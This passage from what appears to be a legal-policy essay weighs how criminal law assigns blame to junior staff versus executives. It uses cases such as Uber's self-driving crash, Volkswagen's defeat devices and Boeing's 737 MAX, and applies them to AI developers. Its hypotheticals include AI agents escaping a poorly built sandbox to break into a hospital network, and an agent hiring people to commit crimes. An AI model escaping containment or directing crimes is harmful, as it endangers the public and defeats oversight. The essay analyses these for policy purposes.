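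The company may also help the prosecutor identify the junior employee. In September 2015 the Justice Department announced that companies would get no credit for cooperating unless they disclosed all relevant facts about individuals' misconduct. The policy was meant to expose executives, but executives often control the company's negotiations with prosecutors. In *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat*, where the scapegoat is the company, Brandon Garrett warns that executives may stay out of trouble while lower-level employees are "thrown under the bus". He does not measure how often this happens.

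### Uber's driver

Rafaela Vasquez was the backup driver, alone in the self-driving Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. "The defendant had one job and one job only," the prosecutor told the judge. Her lawyer replied that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, so a crash was bound to happen eventually.

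The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, gave both sides some support. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, it named the vehicle operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and traced several contributing factors to Uber's poor safety culture. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

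Uber's decisions had made those seconds much more important. Uber switched off the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking, which might have prevented the crash or made it less severe, because its radar might interfere with Uber's. Uber's replacement waited a second before braking hard, and would not brake at full force to make an unavoidable collision less severe. The software could not predict that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and its drivers had encountered jaywalkers. About five months before the crash, Uber stopped putting a second employee in each car. Cameras recorded the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the videos.

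When Uber resumed testing that December, it left Volvo's braking on and changed the frequency of its own radar. So the company had been able to fix the problem, whereas Vasquez could only watch the road, which the NTSB says people do very badly when a machine is driving.

Charging her was defensible, because she had a clear duty and ignored it for much of the trip. Her lawyers said she was looking at work messages on one phone while the television show played on her personal phone. Charging only her looks like scapegoating. But to convict the manager who removed the second employee, a prosecutor would have had to prove that the decision was criminally careless, and it might have seemed reasonable to anyone who trusted the remaining driver.

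### The moral crumple zone

Before prosecutors charged Vasquez, *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) used her case to introduce the idea in its title. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system they only partly controlled fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

Her main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the level of cooling water in the steam generators, so the operators relied on the level in another tank, which stayed full and misled them. A clogged pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, and the managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with it. The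 presidential commission found these wider problems, yet wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

Elish does not say how little control a person must have for blame to be unfair, and her examples differ in how much control people had. The operators at Three Mile Island were trying to do their jobs with false information, while Vasquez could have seen Herzberg by looking up.

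A lab engineer could easily end up in the operators' position. Suppose she normally needs two weeks to build a sandbox, but the launch schedule allows only three days. Her manager has reassigned the colleague who usually checks her work, and somebody else has decided not to run the monitoring software on internal tests. Late on the third day, she mistypes a rule and leaves open a route to the internet, which the agents use to break into a hospital's network.

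She made the mistake, and a competent engineer with two weeks and a reviewer would probably have caught it. The company might truthfully blame the incident on "human error", as developers did after several of the test failures of 2026. That phrase describes only the last thing that went wrong, and omits the schedule, the missing reviewer and the monitoring that was switched off.

A negligence offence would put the junior employee at more risk than the executives, because a jury can see that she typed the wrong rule, while the executives can give sensible reasons for their schedule. A recklessness offence would protect her, since she did not know that the route was open. But if she had noticed the problem, warned her manager and then run the test as instructed, recklessness would be the more dangerous standard for her, because her warning would show that she knew about the problem.

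*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a more extreme case, in which an AI agent hires people online to do parts of a crime they may not understand. If nobody can identify the agent's user, the police can find only the hired worker and may have a strong incentive to hold him responsible. Krook would rather hold developers liable as companies, partly because staff who work on one part of a model may know little about the rest.

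### Volkswagen's engineers

Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that ran the pollution controls fully only during official tests. In the United States, two of its employees went to prison. James Liang, an engineer who helped develop the software, pleaded guilty in 2016 and cooperated with prosecutors. The judge gave him 40 months in prison and a $200,000 fine, more than the prosecutors had asked for. Oliver Schmidt, who ran the company's environmental office in Michigan, received seven years and a $400,000 fine for his part in deceiving regulators. He told the judge that he felt "misused" by his company and had followed a script approved by his superiors.

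Neither Liang nor Schmidt fits the definition of a scapegoat well, because both knew about the cheating and helped with it. But they were also the easiest for American prosecutors to reach. Liang lived in California, and the FBI arrested Schmidt at Miami airport on his way home from a holiday. Prosecutors charged Volkswagen's former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, in 2018, but Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States.

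In May 2025, after a trial of almost four years, a German court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud. Jens Hadler, who had led diesel engine development, received four and a half years, and the engineer Hanno Jelden two years and seven months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025). Heinz-Jakob Neusser received a suspended sentence of one year and three months, Fortune (2025) reports. His was the lightest sentence, although he was the most senior of the four, having been head of development for the Volkswagen brand. That may be fair, since a sentence should depend on how deeply somebody took part. The verdict is under appeal.

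Winterkorn's trial opened in September 2024. It stopped within weeks, after he had an accident at home, and the court later suspended the case because of his health. He denies wrongdoing. One chief executive in the group, Rupert Stadler of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, has been convicted. In 2023 he admitted letting sales continue when he should have realised that cars might have been manipulated, and received a suspended sentence and a fine of €1.1 million.

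The last large trial, of six former executives and employees, began on November 24, 2026. Prosecutors accuse them of knowing about the software and failing to stop the company making and selling the cars. According to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen*, the court has scheduled more than 150 hearings up to December 2028, 13 years after the scandal broke. Brahmann (2026), in *VW-Dieselskandal*, writes that the trials show that the question of who was responsible is still open.

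Germany also prosecuted the engineers' superiors, but those cases took longer and have so far produced lighter sentences. Illegal software is itself evidence against the engineer who wrote it, but to convict a superior of failing to stop it, prosecutors have to prove what he knew and when, often from meetings held more than a decade ago.

### A pilot and two rig supervisors

Mark Forkner was Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX and dealt with the Federal Aviation Administration over how much training pilots would need. In 2016 he discovered in a simulator that a piece of flight software operated at much lower speeds than he had told the agency. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The software later helped cause two crashes that killed 346 people.

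In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to avoid prosecution over the 737 MAX. It admitted in the agreement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration, and the Justice Department said that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct. Nine months later prosecutors charged one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, with fraud. His lawyers said that he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the change to the plane's flight-control software. A jury acquitted him in March 2022 after deliberating for less than two hours. Boeing's former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, was not criminally charged, but paid $1 million that September to settle a civil case alleging that he had misled investors.

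Of these cases, Forkner's comes closest to the definition. He had not designed the software or decided to save airlines money by keeping training short, and the official account of the fraud was convenient for Boeing's leaders. The prosecution's theory had some basis, because he could have corrected what he had told the agency. But even if he was guilty, he had much less control over the aircraft than the people who designed and approved it.

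Something similar happened after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010 and killed 11 workers. Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, BP's supervisors on the rig, had misread a pressure test that showed the well was not sealed. Prosecutors charged each of them with 22 counts of manslaughter and one of pollution. Courts threw out half the manslaughter counts, and prosecutors dropped the rest in 2015. Vidrine pleaded guilty to the pollution charge, a misdemeanour, and received ten months' probation. A jury acquitted Kaluza. A presidential commission had traced most of the mistakes to poor management at BP and two contractors, but prosecutors charged no executive with causing the deaths.

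The law made the supervisors easier targets than executives. One of the manslaughter statutes, which dates from the age of steamboats, covers people employed on a vessel if their negligence kills someone, but covers executives of the company that owns the vessel only if they "knowingly and willfully" allowed the negligence. The supervisors escaped liability under it because courts decided that the part about employees applied to people who run the ship, not to those who drill the well. A legislature that wanted to avoid scapegoating would hold executives to a stricter standard than their staff.

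Prosecutors obtained only one guilty plea in the two cases, to a misdemeanour, so the law's other safeguards partly worked. But Kaluza spent more than three years under indictment, and that prospect would frighten an engineer at a frontier AI developer even if she expected to be acquitted.

### How prosecutors reached Massey's chief executive

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The mine belonged to Massey Energy, whose chief executive was Don Blankenship. In December 2015 a jury convicted him of conspiring to break mine safety rules, and he served a year in prison.

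Prosecutors worked their way up to Don Blankenship, Massey's chief executive. They first convicted Hughie Stover, head of security at the Upper Big Branch mine, of lying to investigators and trying to destroy documents. The mine's superintendent, Gary May, pleaded guilty and cooperated. So did David Hughart, who had run another part of Massey. Hughart told a judge that the chief executive had been behind the practice of warning miners when inspectors were coming. Chris Blanchard, who had run the subsidiary in charge of the mine, testified at Blankenship's trial under an immunity agreement.

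Blankenship was also an unusually easy executive to investigate. He demanded production figures from the mine every half hour and secretly recorded his own telephone calls, so he could hardly claim that filtered reports had left him uninformed. A chief executive who left daily operations to others would have been much harder to convict, even if the mine had been just as dangerous.

Blankenship's subordinates still received longer sentences than he did. Hughart got 42 months, Stover 36 and May 21, while Blankenship got 12. The jury had acquitted him of felonies involving false statements, and wilfully breaking mine safety rules was a misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of one year. Stover's lie to investigators was a felony. An AI law that punished false records more heavily than dangerous decisions could produce the same result, because junior staff write most of the records.

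### The rank of the people prosecuted

Federal prosecutors charged 414 people at 104 companies in connection with the agreements Garrett studied, which let companies avoid conviction. Those charged included 26 chief executives, 13 presidents, 28 chief financial officers and 59 vice-presidents, who together made up 30% of the total. Most of the others were middle managers.

In a summary of the article, Garrett writes that "only a handful" of the cases involved high-level executives, which seems to understate his figures. There were 306 agreements, so if no company had more than one chief executive charged, prosecutors charged the chief executive in about one case in twelve. If the companies had 10,000 employees on average, about three million people worked for them, and roughly one in 7,400 faced charges. On these assumptions, chief executives were far more likely to be charged than employees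 in general.

Counting defendants by rank is a poor test of fairness because a chief executive has far more control than an average employee. The figures cannot show whether the middle managers were actually responsible or took the blame for people above them. They suggest that the worry about "junior staff" is slightly misplaced. At a frontier AI developer, the people most like Garrett's defendants would be research leads and heads of infrastructure, who are senior enough to approve a test and close enough to it to leave evidence.

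Prosecutors lost 52 cases before trial and failed to convict 11 of the 53 people whose trials ended in a verdict. Only 42% of those convicted went to prison. A later study, *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, found that individuals had become less likely to be held criminally liable over the preceding decade. These findings make mass punishment of AI engineers look unlikely. But if prosecutors bring only a few cases, they have more reason to choose ones they can win.

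### Protecting people with little control

The simplest protection is a seniority threshold, which limits an offence to people above a certain rank. Ordinary engineers would know the offence does not apply to them, but a threshold works badly if the law relies on job titles. Some AI companies call nearly all their researchers "member of technical staff", including people who direct very large projects. British law on corporate crime has a better definition, which treats someone as a senior manager if they play a significant role in managing a substantial part of the organisation's activities, whatever their title.

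A test of actual control, such as *Park*'s requirement of a power to prevent the violation, follows responsibility more closely. But if physical ability is enough to count as control, the test will catch even the most junior staff, since nearly anyone on call can stop a training run, just as Vasquez could brake. A fairer version would treat a person as having control only if she could have stopped the run or repaired the safeguard on her own authority, with the time and information she had, and without risking her job. That would exclude the engineer with three days to build a sandbox but include the executive who set the deadline.

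Immunity for staff who report dangers would help an engineer whose own warning proves that she knew of the danger. American law offers little immunity of this kind. A 2016 federal statute protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to the government to report a suspected crime, but only from liability for the disclosure. A wider immunity should require a specific warning, given promptly to someone who could act on it. Otherwise staff would protect themselves by sending vague warnings about everything, and managers would stop reading them. The immunity should also end if the engineer later made the danger worse, for example by removing the filter she had complained about.

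Companies can also move blame downwards by contract. A developer might make an engineer certify that a sandbox is secure, or make a small testing firm promise to pay for the damage if a model escapes. Nobody can transfer criminal guilt this way, but the paperwork can make the weaker party look responsible. California limits this practice by requiring employers to cover losses that employees suffer from obeying instructions, "even though unlawful", unless the employee believed at the time that the instructions were unlawful. Employees cannot waive this right. The California rule fills part of the gap in Delaware law, which leaves most engineers dependent on their employer's goodwill. However, it does not cover independent contractors, and it cannot protect anyone from prison. An AI law could add that a signed promise does not count as evidence of control unless the person who signed it had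 the authority and resources to keep it.

### The case against a full exemption

Exempting junior staff from every offence would be an easy way to protect them, but it would also cover those who knowingly help their employer cheat. Volkswagen could not have cheated without engineers like Liang, who knew what the software was for. If the law had exempted him because of his rank, he could have gone on improving it without any personal risk.

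The objection is stronger in AI, where a small number of researchers have rare skills and great bargaining power. Many could find another job within days, so they have much less excuse for obeying a dangerous order than a coal miner in a town with one employer. Suppose a legislature bans a kind of model and a chief executive decides to build it anyway. This is harder for him if his researchers risk prison too, because he has to find dozens of people willing to break the law with him, any of whom might report him.

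Exempting junior staff would also make it harder to convict executives. The superintendent at Upper Big Branch cooperated because he faced prison himself, and a witness who faces no risk of prosecution has less reason to testify against his employer. Prosecutors therefore have some reason to charge junior people first. This can look like scapegoating until they charge executives, and may well be scapegoating if they never do.

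The Clean Air Act offers a compromise. It exempts most ordinary employees from its negligence offence. For its other main offences, it exempts employees who were doing their normal work under their employer's orders, unless the violation was "knowing and willful". Applied to AI, this would protect the engineer who mistyped a rule, and usually the one who ran a weakly guarded test because her manager told her to, but not an engineer who removed the filter knowing that this was a crime.

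A defence based on orders also gives staff a reason to get instructions in writing, which creates the evidence about executives that prosecutors usually lack. Managers might respond by giving riskier instructions aloud, but an engineer who needed a written order for her own protection could refuse to act until she had it.

### Whom each proposal exposes

The main proposals differ greatly in what they would mean for an engineer with no authority over schedules or releases.

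| Proposal | Whom the wording reaches | Risk to the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Slabe's failure-to-prevent offence | The company only | None |
| SB 1047's sworn certificate, before August 2024 | The person who signs | None, unless she signs |
| Aguirre's plan | Executives and board members at serious fault | None |
| Tsetis's proposal | Executives who ignore or hide known dangers | None |
| Future of Life Institute's draft bill | Developers, perhaps including people with day-to-day managerial authority | Very low, and only civil |
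| A rule like *Park*'s | Anyone with the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation | Low, unless being on call counts as authority |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | "Developers" and "operators" of agents | High if "developer" includes individual staff |
| Tennessee's SB 1493 | Anyone who knowingly trains a forbidden system | High if she works on the training |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Any person who intentionally or recklessly breaks the ban | High if she knows what the model might become |

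The proposals that would punish executives for bad decisions are mostly worded in ways that protect junior staff. The bans expose junior engineers because they punish the work of building a system. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, a prosecutor could use the company's code records to prove which engineers had worked on a model. It could be harder to prove that the chief executive knew the model might acquire a forbidden trait, unless the engineers had told him in writing.

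It could still be fair to include engineers in a ban. Someone who deliberately helps build a system that the law forbids because it might kill everyone is not a scapegoat, even if she is junior. It would be unfair to hold her liable if she had only a vague idea of the risk and no say over whether the training continued. Congress could exclude most such cases by making ordinary staff liable only if they acted knowingly, and applying a recklessness standard only to people with the authority to stop the project.

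The AI Agent Accountability Act needs a similar limit more urgently. Without one, its negligence standard could make the engineer who mistyped a rule liable, but not the people who set her three-day deadline.
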